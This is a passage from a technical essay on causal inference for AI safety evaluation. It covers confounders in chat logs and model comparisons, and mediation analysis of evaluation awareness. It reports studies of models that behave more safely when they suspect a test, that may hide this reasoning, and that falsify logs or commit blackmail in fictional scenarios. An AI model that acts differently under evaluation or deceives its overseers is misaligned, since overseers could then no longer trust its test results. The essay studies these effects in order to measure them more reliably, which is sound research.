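    =  5% − 2.6%  =  2.4%
```

If the propensity scores were wrong but the outcome model was right, the outcome model's errors would average zero at each risk level and the answer would again be 2.4%.

Double machine learning suits cases where X is something like the whole text of a conversation. As Frauen and colleagues describe it, flexible models first predict both the treatment and the outcome from X. The analyst then uses the prediction errors to estimate the effect, checking whether conversations that were filtered more than predicted had less harm than predicted. The analyst normally trains the models on one part of the data and computes the errors on another, so that overfitting doesn't bias the estimate. The simplest form assumes the effect is the same for everyone, so it matches the linear regression here, while versions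 built on the doubly robust formula recover −2.4.

All these methods depend on exchangeability given X. A better model of the text cannot correct for something that affected both the filter and the outcome but left no trace in the logs.

### Prompt difficulty

Prompt difficulty confounds any comparison in which the system reacts to the prompt. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that chooses which model answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs. Similarly, a service that routes suspicious requests to its most cautious model could record a higher harm rate for that model. Frauen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for backdoor adjustment. They should be if the router's choice depends only on logged inputs and chance, but many logs mix decisions from several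 past routers with manual overrides.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, measured what ignoring this problem can cost. They used a collection of about 44,000 prompts that 13 models had all answered, and hid all but one answer to each prompt. A model was more likely to keep its answer if it had done well on that prompt. This produced selective logs for which the researchers still knew the missing outcomes. They then trained routers on those logs and scored the quality of the answers the routers obtained, ignoring cost:

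| Router's training | Score |
|---|---|
| Selective logs, no adjustment | 66.9 |
| Selective logs, six adjusted methods | 83.3 to 85.0 |
| All answers from all models | 86.0 |

Adjustment recovered most of the loss, but one of the adjusted methods did worse than the unadjusted one once the researchers gave cost a moderate or high weight. Every model in the simulation had some chance of answering every prompt, which makes adjustment easier than it is with real logs. However, selection depended on how well each model had actually done, which makes adjustment harder than it is with real logs. The numerical summary of the prompt captures that performance only partly, so exchangeability probably didn't hold exactly.

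A safety study can remove prompt difficulty as a confounder by design if it gives every model matched versions of the same request. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more specific wording made 25 models less safe, using an abstract version and a more specific version of each of 120 harmful intents. A model might respond differently just because it understood one version and not the other, so the researchers asked each model in a separate run to state the intent behind the prompt, and scored its answer from 0 to 4. Their main analysis kept only pairs in which the model scored at least 3 on both versions.

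| Pairs included | Number | Change in refusals | Change in unsafe cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | −16.4 points | +10.2 points |
| Intent recovered in both versions | 2,335 | −17.5 points | +10.7 points |
| Full score on both versions | 766 | −6.4 points | +3.7 points |

When the researchers matched pairs with equal recovery scores, an overall safety rating fell by 0.37 on a five-level scale, close to the 0.42 for all pairs. Failure to understand the request is therefore unlikely to explain most of the overall effect. Under the strictest rule, the effects were smaller and statistically inconclusive, which the researchers treat as a limit on their finding. The 766 pairs that met this rule may come from different models and topics than the rest, so the smaller figures don't show that full understanding protects a model.

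The first row of the table does not need this matching to remove confounding, because the researchers wrote every intent both ways. How well a model recovers the intent can depend on the wording, so this measure fails condition 1 of the backdoor criterion. Matching on it limits the comparison to prompts that the model understands in both forms. A log analyst who wants to adjust for difficulty should use a measure that the component cannot change, such as a rating of the prompt made before the model replies.

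### Training on confounded outcomes

Confounding can also enter a model through its training data. Developers often have records of which texts earned clicks or high ratings, and may train a model to produce more texts like those. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, tested this kind of training with answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays received higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a model to prefer higher-scoring answers.

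A model trained to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers, about the one in seven expected from the data, while the model trained on scores wrote it in 21.2%. The day of the week had affected both the phrase and the score, and training rewarded the phrase as if it caused high scores. Safety ratings could mislead in the same way. If users who ask harmless questions give higher ratings and also tend to receive cheerful replies, training on the ratings may reward cheerfulness.

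Loghmani also compared logs with experiments, using headlines that a news site had tested against each other in randomized experiments. Models learned to predict which of two headlines would get more clicks, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model trained on the experiments scored 0.82. A model trained on one headline from each test, as if the site had kept only ordinary logs, scored 0.74, which is still well above guessing. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of data rather than confounding, because the log-trained model saw only about a quarter as many headlines.

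A simulation shows how a confounder can hide a real effect. Loghmani let clicks depend on a headline's sentiment and on the popularity of its topic, and made popular topics go with sad headlines:

```
clicks      =  sentiment  +  0.1 × popularity  +  noise
popularity  =  region of the team  −  10.5 × sentiment  +  noise

clicks      =  −0.05 × sentiment  +  0.1 × region  +  noise
```

The last line substitutes the second into the first. Each unit of positive sentiment raises clicks by 1 when popularity is fixed, but in the raw data sentiment has a slightly negative association with clicks. A model trained on raw clicks produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, only slightly above the untrained model's 0.45. Adding each topic's popularity as an input to training raised the average only to between 0.49 and 0.52. Popularity and sentiment were almost perfectly negatively correlated,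 so there was little independent variation for separating their effects.

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much popularity contributes to clicks and subtracts that amount before training. It makes this estimate using an instrument, a variable that affects clicks only by changing popularity. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 of a model trained on the true sentiment with noise added. In the simulation, the method was guaranteed to subtract the right variable in the right form, but a developer with real ratings would have to assume that it does.

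### Capability as a confounder between released models

Comparing released models is harder than analysing logs, because the unit is a whole model and there are only dozens of them. Suppose an analyst finds that models trained with a certain safety method comply with fewer harmful requests. Several other things may differ between the groups:

| Confounder | Why it may differ between the groups | Why it may affect safety |
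|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developers apply the method to some base models more than others | Pretraining leaves different habits |
| General capability | Well-funded laboratories adopt new methods first | Capable models recognise more risks but also complete more harmful tasks |
| Developer | Each developer has its own training recipe | Policies, data and other safeguards |
| Release date | Methods spread over time | Everything else in training changes too |

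With capability, a simple formula gives the bias from leaving it out, if its effect is linear and the same in both groups:

```
bias  =  effect of capability on harm  ×  capability gap between the groups
```

Suppose the treated models score 10 points higher on a capability test than the untreated models, and each point lowers the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points. An intervention with no effect would then appear to lower the harm rate by 3 percentage points. If each point instead raised the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points, the same intervention would appear to raise it by 3.

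*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, suggested that capability would usually make a safety method look better than it is. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score, the weighted combination of twelve benchmarks that varied most across the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in those benchmarks. They then correlated it with the models' rankings on tests that researchers used as evidence of safety or alignment. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a model rates answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a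 post about the study, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks examined were highly correlated with capability.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena largely reward helpful answers, so their link to capability isn't surprising. Later work on newer models and tests closer to harmful behaviour found a more varied pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests labelled as measuring ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests that had the same label, but the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) were exceptions, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

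Desai and colleagues show how a bias test can end up measuring reasoning. One item in the bias benchmark BBQ states that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model might output "John" either because of bias or because it misread the passage. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

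For agents, the answer depends on the outcome and on which models the analyst includes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge tests and correlated it with several kinds of behaviour:

| Outcome (higher is better) | Correlation, 20 or 21 models | Correlation, 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at ordinary tasks | +0.60 | Not measured |
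| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts | +0.08 | +0.34 |

The changes between the two safety columns could be due to chance. Small samples can produce large correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

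Other agent studies also disagree about how capability relates to safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over many steps, found that more capable models behaved more safely, though it left out runs that the agent failed to execute. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relation between capability and a tendency to choose dangerous actions. Part of the difference comes from scoring. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang, Han and colleagues used, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on a hard science test, had the best AgentHarm score in their main comparison.

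An analyst therefore can't assume that leaving out capability biases a comparison in a known direction. Capability confounds a given comparison only if it differs between models with and without the component, and the correlations don't prove that it does. If it does differ, the safest measure to adjust for is the base model's score before safety training, because safety training may change the finished model's score.

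### Base model, developer and release date

Many released models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Suppose, hypothetically, that models built on base P comply with 10% of harmful requests and models built on base Q comply with 30%, whether or not developers apply a particular safety method. If eight of ten treated models are built on P and eight of ten untreated models are built on Q, the average compliance rates are 14% and 26%. The method appears to reduce compliance by 12 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Comparing only models with the same base removes the gap. Large differences between base models are realistic, since Chang and colleagues traced the largest share of the variation in safety-training failures to pretraining data.

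*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common confounder in data on more than 1,500 leaderboard models. It examines how capabilities such as instruction-following and mathematical reasoning depend on each other, and concludes that controlling for the base model is essential. With that many models, an analyst can make comparisons within each base, but public data on safety methods rarely cover so many.

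After adjusting for capability, Wang, Han and colleagues found that differences between developers were associated with roughly a third of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaks, and over half of the variation on jailbreaks. Within single developers, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 and +0.26, respectively. They stress that these associations are not causal, because the two knowledge tests used to measure capability may miss skills that matter for agents, and the study included only a few models from each developer.

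Comparing models from the same developer holds much of the training recipe fixed. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a continually updated safety benchmark, reports scores from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two DeepSeek models are much closer, at 0.48 for the reasoning model R1 and 0.52 for V3.2 without reasoning. This pair gives a better comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models than two models from different companies would, but V3.2 is also the later release, and *AIR-BENCH Live* acknowledges that one pair can't settle how the two kinds of model compare.

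The effect of a new safety method is difficult to separate from that of release date, because a developer that adopts the method usually keeps it. Later models then have the method along with newer data and other changes. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns among models released before October 2024 and among those released after, which suggests that their correlations don't come from pooling older and newer models. But splitting models by date doesn't separate the effect of one component from those of the many others introduced in the same year.

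A few dozen models are too few to adjust for all these variables at once. In the larger sample of Wang, Han and colleagues, 41 models came from 12 developers, and only six developers had at least four models. Stratifying by base model and release date as well as developer would leave almost no two models to compare. When the component is a training method, training the same base model with and without it gives stronger evidence than any adjustment of leaderboard data.

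### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an estimate could be if exchangeability fails. Without exchangeability or any substitute for it, we can learn very little from the chat logs. The 7,600 unfiltered conversations might all have gone well or all have gone badly with the filter on, and the same is true of the 2,400 filtered ones with it off, so the filter's effect could be anywhere from −23.9 to +76.1 points.

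Limiting how strong the hidden confounder can be gives a narrower range. Suppose customers can switch the filter off, and those who want harmful content are more likely to do so. Let p be how many times as common such customers are in unfiltered conversations as in filtered ones at the same risk level. Let h be how many times as likely harm is when the customer wants it. The confounder can distort the ratio between the two harm rates by a factor of at most

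```
(p × h) / (p + h − 1)
```

The filter appears to multiply harm by 0.5. If p and h are both 2, the factor is 4/3 and the true ratio is at most 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3, so the filter would still prevent at least a third of the harm.

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, is the smallest value that p and h could both have if the confounder explains the whole effect. With R = 1 / 0.5 = 2,

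```
E-value  =  R + √(R × (R − 1))  =  2 + √2  ≈  3.4
```

For the end of the 95% interval closest to no effect, where the ratio is about 0.65, the E-value is 2.4.

A confounder of strength 3.4 removes the effect only in the extreme case where all unfiltered conversations, but 29% of filtered ones, come from customers who want harmful content. If the shares were 34% and 10%, which have the same ratio, harm would have to be about eight times as likely in these customers' conversations to remove the effect. The E-value is therefore a cautious threshold, and a confounder that exceeds it may not explain the effect.

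Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on what else is known about the logs. High-risk conversations were about 13 times as common among filtered conversations as among unfiltered ones, and their harm rate was 20 times that of low-risk conversations, so this service has confounders much stronger than 3.4. If the service chose at random which conversations to filter within each risk level, no other confounder remains. If customers could opt out, the analyst would need a record of who did. Frauen and colleagues note that researchers have not yet worked out how to adapt sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models, where the hidden variable may be hard to measure, such as the difficulty of a prompt.

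## Mediators and colliders, and the case of evaluation awareness

The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for anything the treatment changes. Developers are tempted to break this rule when they ask why a model did well on a safety test. Language models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. Safety training might make a model behave better everywhere, or it might make the model recognise tests more often and behave well only then. An analyst who tries to distinguish these possibilities by comparing rollouts before and after training, separately for those that mention a test and those that don't, can find an effect where none exists.

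### Splitting rollouts by awareness

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs the same 100 tests before and after a stage of safety training. The model behaves harmfully in 2% of the 50 tests that are obviously artificial and in 20% of the 50 that are subtle. Neither the training nor the model's awareness has any effect on harm. Before training, the model mentions being tested in 40 of the obvious tests and none of the subtle ones. Afterwards, it does so in all 50 obvious tests and 30 of the subtle ones.

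| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Aware rollouts | 40 obvious | 50 obvious, 30 subtle |
| Harm among aware rollouts | 2% | 8.75% |
| Unaware rollouts | 10 obvious, 50 subtle | 20 subtle |
| Harm among unaware rollouts | 17% | 20% |
| Harm overall | 11% | 11% |

Harm appears to rise by 6.75 points among aware rollouts and by 3 points among unaware ones, although the overall rate hasn't moved. Across both runs 60% of rollouts are aware, so standardising over awareness gives a harmful "effect" of 5.25 points. The causal graph shows where it comes from:

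```
training → awareness ← obviousness of the test → harm
```

Awareness is a collider here, because training and obviousness both cause it. The untrained model mentions a test only when the test is obvious, but the trained model may also mention subtle tests, which produce more harm. Training and subtlety are unrelated across all 200 rollouts but are positively correlated within both the aware and the unaware groups.

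The bias can also make a safety component look more effective than it is. If we swap the two columns, so that training makes the model mention tests less often, harm appears to fall in both groups. Splitting the tests by how obvious they are avoids the problem, since training can't change how the developer wrote them. The harm rate is then 2% for obvious tests and 20% for subtle ones, both before and after training.

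Some researchers drop the aware rollouts and analyse the rest, which also conditions on awareness. In the example, this leaves harm rates of 17% against 20%. Dropping only a few rollouts has little effect, because removing a share f of them can't change the harm rate by more than f. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares how 15 models respond to a hint in the user's message and to the same kind of hint in a tool's output. Dropping aware transcripts removed 2.7% of the user-message transcripts and 0.9% of the tool-output transcripts, so it could have changed the average gap between them by at most 3.6 points. No model's gap shrank by more than 0.2 points. The researchers still warn of selection effects and of errors by the judge that flagged awareness.

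### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the example above, awareness had no effect on harm. If it does affect harm, it is a mediator as well as a collider, and the developer may want to know how much of the training's effect occurs through awareness. Let A = 1 for the trained model and 0 for the untrained one. Let M(a) be 1 if a rollout would mention a test under treatment a, and let Y(a, m) be the outcome if we set training to a and awareness to m.

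```
total effect                    E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
controlled direct effect at m   E[Y(1, m)]    − E[Y(0, m)]
natural direct effect           E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
natural indirect effect         E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]
```

The total effect includes any effect that training has through awareness, and an analyst can estimate it without measuring awareness. A controlled direct effect holds awareness at one chosen value in both models. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains that natural effects instead use the values the mediator would take under each treatment. The natural direct effect sets the trained model's awareness to what it would have been without training, and the natural indirect effect is the rest of the total effect.

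Take a second invented example, in which both training and awareness reduce harm, and awareness has no common cause with harm:

| | Harm if unaware | Harm if aware | Share aware | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| After training | 12% | 4% | 70% | 6.4% |

The total effect is −10.6 points. The controlled direct effect is −8 points if the model is never aware and −1 point if it always is. If the share of aware rollouts had not changed, the trained model would have a harm rate of 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%. The natural direct effect is therefore −6.6 points and the natural indirect effect is −4.0 points, so the change in awareness accounts for 38% of the improvement.

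That percentage depends on the order in which we make the two changes. If we first raise the untrained model's awareness to 70%, its harm rate falls from 17% to 9.5%, so awareness accounts for 7.5 of the 10.6 points, or 71%. The effects of training and awareness overlap, as those of the output filter and the safety prompt did.

A developer who cares about ordinary use doesn't have to choose between 38% and 71%. If the model seldom thinks about tests in deployment, the relevant quantity is the controlled direct effect for an unaware model, −8 points. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) give some support for that condition in OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*. They looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model is in. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding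 conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These counts miss any metagaming the models didn't write down.

### What mediation analysis has to assume

*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* (2023) sets out the usual assumptions. With X for what the analyst measured before the treatment, they are

```
1.  Y(a', m), M(a)  ⊥  A      | X
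2.  Y(a', m)        ⊥  M(a)   | A = a, X
3.  P(A = a | X = x) > 0   and   P(M = m | A = a, X = x) > 0
```

for every combination of a, a′, m and x. The first is ordinary exchangeability, and randomising the treatment secures it. The second is exchangeability for the mediator: among rollouts of the same model with the same X, those that mention a test must be comparable to those that don't. Randomising the training does nothing for this assumption, because nobody randomised the awareness. In the first invented example it fails unless X includes the obviousness of the test.

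Including obviousness then violates the third assumption, common support for the mediator. The untrained model never mentions a test in a subtle scenario, and the trained model always does in an obvious one. The developer wants to know, among other things, how the trained model would behave in an obvious test that it failed to notice, but the logs contain no such cases.

Natural effects are harder to identify than controlled ones because they involve Y(1, M(0)), the outcome the trained model would have with the untrained model's awareness. *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions* (2020) points out that this outcome is never observed. With language models, a researcher could partly get around this by running the untrained model on a prompt, noting whether it mentions a test, and editing the trained model's reasoning to match. This works only if the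 edit changes nothing but awareness.

A further difficulty arises if training also changes some other cause of both awareness and harm. For example, safety training might make a model more suspicious of users' motives, which might lead it both to mention tests and to refuse requests. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that natural effects are then not identified without additional assumptions, even if the analyst measures the suspicion, and it therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis. Controlled direct effects can still be identifiable, through methods that adjust for suspicion while accounting for training's effect on it.

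### Experiments that change the reasoning

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness contributes to good test results. The most useful experiments change awareness directly, which removes the confounding between awareness and harm. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then changed the models' awareness by editing their reasoning about being tested. Reasoning about being evaluated reduced the rate of covert actions, according to a summary of the dispute in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Part of the measured gain from the training may therefore come from awareness.

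An analyst can edit the reasoning to estimate how a mention of a test affects one model's behaviour. To find how much of the training's effect comes from such mentions, the analyst also needs to know how much more common training made them. In the second invented example, a mention lowers harm in the trained model by 8 points and training raises the frequency of mentions by 50 percentage points, so the indirect effect is a reduction in harm of 0.5 × 8 = 4 points.

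Mentions of evaluation can become more common without any safety training. OpenAI tracked them during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities. The share of rollouts that mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. In one alignment test, a model fills in a private survey about its tendency to seek power and then must give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Reasoning about oversight increased on this test, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Awareness may still have an effect, because the same training changed much else about the model.

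According to Heidari and colleagues, Aranguri and Bloom found in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) that stated awareness was correlated with safer behaviour across models, and that it caused more refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on a set of dangerous requests called FORTRESS. The correlation alone is weak evidence that awareness makes models behave more safely, because obvious tests can produce both awareness and good behaviour. In the first invented example, this is the only reason the untrained model's harm rate is 2% when it is aware and 17% when it isn't. The causal result for Kimi K2.5 avoids this objection but covers only one model.

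Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). They compared reasoning that open-weight models had produced themselves, and also inserted text about being tested into the start of the reasoning. Heidari and colleagues summarise the causal effect on benchmark behaviour as limited.

The largest reported effects are in *Evaluation Faking* (2025). Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models harmful requests wrapped in a role-play jailbreak, and began each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that it was being evaluated. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B, though several models hardly changed. The fixed statement may have worked partly by interrupting the role-play, which would make responses safer whether or not the model believed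 it was being tested.

In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues changed the models' training rather than their reasoning, by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents that describe how evaluations work. Heidari and colleagues report that the models then scored safer on safety benchmarks, even though their rollouts contained no stated awareness of being tested. Filtering out every rollout that mentioned a test would therefore have removed none of them, and the scores would have stayed just as distorted.

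These experiments have different estimands, so some of their results can be true together:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Schoen and colleagues | Reasoning about being tested | Effect of stated awareness on covert actions |
| Aranguri and Bloom, on Kimi K2.5 | Stated awareness | Effect of stated awareness on refusals |
| Knecht and colleagues | The start of the reasoning | Effect of stated awareness on benchmark behaviour |
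| Fan and colleagues | The start of the reasoning | Effect of putting a statement into every rollout |
| Deckenbach and colleagues | Training documents | Total effect of learning how evaluations work |

None of the rows gives the controlled direct effect of safety training. A developer could estimate it with a factorial experiment, running the models from before and after the training, both with mentions of tests removed from their reasoning. The difference in harm between those two arms is the direct effect for a model that doesn't mention tests, again assuming the removal has no other effect.

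### Forcing a statement and removing one

With Y = 1 for a safe response, the experiment by Fan and colleagues measured the first of these two quantities:

```
forcing a statement everywhere      E[Y(a, 1)] − E[Y(a)]
removing the statements that occur  E[Y(a)]    − E[Y(a, 0)]
```

The second is the amount by which stated awareness inflates a test score. It can't exceed the share of rollouts that contain a statement, however strongly each statement affects behavior. Without the inserted text, QwQ-32B mentioned being evaluated in 12% of its rollouts and behaved safely in 9%. Removing every mention could therefore have lowered its safety score by at most 9 points, while inserting one raised the score by 89. Treating the 89 points as the inflation in ordinary tests would overstate it by a factor of about ten or more.

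This can explain how an effect can be strong per rollout but small on scores. It can't fully explain why Knecht and colleagues found so little effect, because they inserted statements too. Differences between the models, the tests and the inserted wording are possible reasons.

Wording is a plausible explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes cases where Qwen3-32B reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasons that the user is testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher in the first kind of case. These are associations, and more dangerous requests may both lower compliance and prompt more talk of boundaries. But if even part of the gap is causal, "aware" is a treatment with several versions, and an experiment's result depends on which version the researchers inserted.

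Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes. In one setting, Fan and colleagues gave models a memory containing their five most recent evaluation records. In 92% of its rollouts, DeepSeek-R1 then mentioned that it was being evaluated, but it behaved safely in only 7%. In the plain setting, the figures were 6% and 1%.

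Other researchers tell the model about the evaluation in the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, reports this experiment and also compares rollouts by whether they mentioned an evaluation. Those that did showed somewhat less bias. Adding an explicit note about evaluation had a much larger effect, bringing the bias almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and making it negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison between rollouts suffers from the confounding described above. The researchers controlled the note, so its total effect is easier to identify, but a note may change behaviour through paths other than stated awareness, and a model may treat an announcement differently from its own suspicion.

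### Awareness that the model doesn't state

All of these analyses need a measure of awareness, and a model's written statements may be a poor one. Heidari and colleagues tested six open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. At its best layer in each model, the probe distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts fairly well, yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's and the judge's scores was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models, scores from a random direction correlated with the judge's at least as well. A high correlation would have been difficult to obtain with so few statements to predict, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of being evaluated because it doesn't mention it.

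The judge's instructions matter as much. Heidari and colleagues first used a four-point scale, with an instruction to choose the lower category when in doubt, and found some awareness in about 3–6% of responses from the Olmo models after their later training. When they rescored the same responses from 0 to 100, 57–67% scored above zero, mostly near the top of the scale. An analyst who splits rollouts by stated awareness would get almost entirely different groups from the two scales.

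Unstated awareness could also explain improvements that stated awareness can't. OpenAI describes a test in which a model may falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted limit. From the end of capabilities training to the released o3, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Before the fall, at least half of the samples contained both, because the two percentages add up to 150.1%. Afterwards, written metagaming can explain good behaviour in at most 2.7% of samples. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming while still relying on it. OpenAI says it is working on ways to distinguish the two.

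Fan and colleagues found a similar result for Qwen2.5-72B. In the plain setting, the model behaved safely in 72% of rollouts and mentioned an evaluation in 9%. In another setting, the prompt included background on safety evaluations and recent evaluation records, but also stated that no evaluation was taking place. Safe responses rose to 96%, while mentions fell to 5%. Either the model recognised the test without mentioning it, or the extra material made it more cautious in some other way.

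### A model whose behaviour under test is known

Steering might suppress stated and unstated awareness together. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies activations linked to test awareness and steers models towards or away from it. This changed safety behaviour significantly, and differently across models. But a steering vector can affect refusals directly as well as through awareness. Editing individual neurons raises the same problem. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed neurons linked to stated awareness, and the missing statements explained only 4–10% of the resulting fall in refusals. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved on the same task in deployment, so nobody can check whether steering has reproduced that behaviour.

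In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore built a model with a known difference between its behaviour in evaluation and in deployment. They chose a harmless behaviour, writing Python type hints, which are optional labels that state what kind of data a variable holds. They first trained the model on documents, some of which said that it used type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and others that it could recognise a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. They then reinforced the use of type hints in evaluation settings through expert iteration, which trains a model on selected samples of its own output. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment.

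We can therefore judge steering by how close it brings the rate in tests to the rate in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that the model uses type hints in 80% of tests and 20% of deployment tasks, and that steering lowers the rate in tests to 25%. Steering has then closed 55 points of the 60-point gap, or 92%. A vector that merely discouraged type hints could do the same, so the experimenter should also apply the vector in deployment. If it works through awareness, the 20% rate there should stay roughly the same.

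Hua and colleagues report that steering made the model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment, even with the cue present. They built the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so it can't reflect the link that training created between tests and type hints. Auditors of a real model are in a similar position, since they don't know in advance which behaviours change under test.

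The experiment is good evidence that steering can recover deployment behaviour when a model has learned to behave differently when it is being tested. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because a vector for test awareness is more likely to overlap with a model's representation of harm than with its use of type hints. Comparisons with control vectors are relevant to this problem. The researchers also explicitly taught the model the link between awareness and behaviour, and a link that emerges during ordinary training may work differently.

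Models of this kind can also show what happens when researchers remove only the statements. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, resampled parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of an evaluation. In their main model, a version of Nemotron, type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in tests than in deployment. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Resampling keeps the text natural because the model writes every word, but reasoning selected for not mentioning a test may differ from the original in other ways. Even so, the 65-point gap means that a developer can't assume a model is behaving as it would in deployment just because its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

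## Negative controls

Hua and colleagues could check their steering against a known answer, which auditors of an ordinary model don't have. Suppose a steering vector meant to suppress test awareness makes a model commit blackmail more often. The cause may be reduced test awareness, or any large change to the model's activations might have had the same effect. A negative control helps distinguish these explanations. It is a treatment or outcome for which researchers already know the true effect is zero, so any effect they find must have another source.

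### Control outcomes and control exposures

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2022), in *Negative controls*, define a negative control outcome as a variable that the treatment does not affect. A negative control exposure is a variable that does not affect the outcome, except possibly through the treatment. With U for a hidden confounder:

```
U → A,  U → Y,  A → Y     the comparison of interest
U → N                     N, a control outcome: no arrow from A to N
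U → Z                     Z, a control exposure: no arrow from Z to Y
```

A negative control needs a true null effect, and it must also be open to the same biases as the real comparison. Lipsitch and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the common causes of the treatment and the control outcome should overlap as far as possible with those of the treatment and the real outcome. In the standard example, Jackson and colleagues found in 2006 that elderly people vaccinated against flu died less often than unvaccinated ones even before the flu season, when the vaccine could not yet be protecting them. Healthier people were apparently more likely to get the vaccine, which would also make it look more effective than it was during the season.

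The chat service has a good negative control outcome in the model's draft. The filter acts only on a draft that already exists, so in a conversation with a single reply it can't change how harmful the draft is. Yet the topic affects the draft just as it affects the reply. Take the earlier invented log in which the service filtered half of 10,000 conversations, most of them risky:

| | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference |
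|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful draft | 12.8% | 5.6% | +7.2 points |
| Harmful reply | 6.4% | 5.6% | +0.8 points |

The filter cannot have caused the 7.2-point difference in drafts, so the two groups must have differed beforehand. The difference disappears within each topic, since 20% of drafts on risky topics and 2% of drafts on ordinary ones are harmful with or without the filter. This is some evidence that topic was the confounder.

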